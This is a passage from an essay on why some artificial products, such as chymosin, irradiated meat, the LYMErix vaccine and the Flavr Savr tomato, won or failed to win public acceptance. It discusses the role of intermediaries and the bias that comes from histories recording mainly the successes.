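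Intermediaries seem to matter in almost every case, but it also matters how much they would lose by dropping the product. Cheesemakers needed a reliable supply of rennet, so they had a reason to keep using chymosin whatever campaigners said. Supermarkets could drop modified purée and sell ordinary purée at little cost. Mohorčich makes a similar point about European food companies, which already had suppliers of unmodified ingredients and did not need the biotechnology firms. A trusted intermediary therefore protects a product much better when the intermediary would struggle to replace it.

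Juma's account explains margarine and chymosin better than any theory about naturalness, since the dairy industry fought the first and welcomed the second. It also explains part of the opposition to pasteurisation. It explains IVF and the purée much less well, because no threatened industry led the opposition to them. Mohorčich's account fits the purée well, but it is so broad that it could explain almost any outcome after the fact, because most new products raise some combination of worries.

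### The products that histories leave out

Most of these cases are famous, which makes them a biased sample. People remember IVF because it succeeded, while products that never reached the shops leave little history to write about. Suppose 30 products met all three conditions and 15 of them failed. In a book about ten of the successes, every product would have met the conditions, even though half of all the products that met them failed.

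Some artificial products have failed to win wide acceptance. Irradiation kills dangerous bacteria in food much as pasteurisation does, and American regulators approved it for poultry in 1990 and red meat in 1997, but very little of the meat in American shops is irradiated. Irradiated meat carries a special symbol on the packet, shoppers can already kill the bacteria by cooking, and no city has made irradiation compulsory. A historian who looked only at pasteurisation would expect irradiation to be more widely used.

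LYMErix, a Lyme disease vaccine, went on sale in the United States in 1998. It prevented about three-quarters of cases after three doses. Some recipients blamed it for arthritis, although regulators found no good evidence that it was the cause. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 2002 because of poor sales, which left people with no vaccine against Lyme disease.

Aversion does not explain every failure. Mohorčich describes the Flavr Savr, a modified tomato that Calgene launched in America in 1994 with a clear label and a telephone number for questions. Shoppers wanted it, but Calgene knew little about transporting fruit and lost so much of it that the tomato never made a profit. An engineered potato failed because restaurant chains told farmers they feared campaigns against their French fries, and farmers stopped planting it before most diners had an opinion.

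Histories of resistance can also leave out the cases in which the resisters were right. From 1960, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, because she wanted better evidence of safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies outside the United States. The company waiting for her decision must have seen her as one more official holding up a useful product, though she was not averse to artificial drugs.
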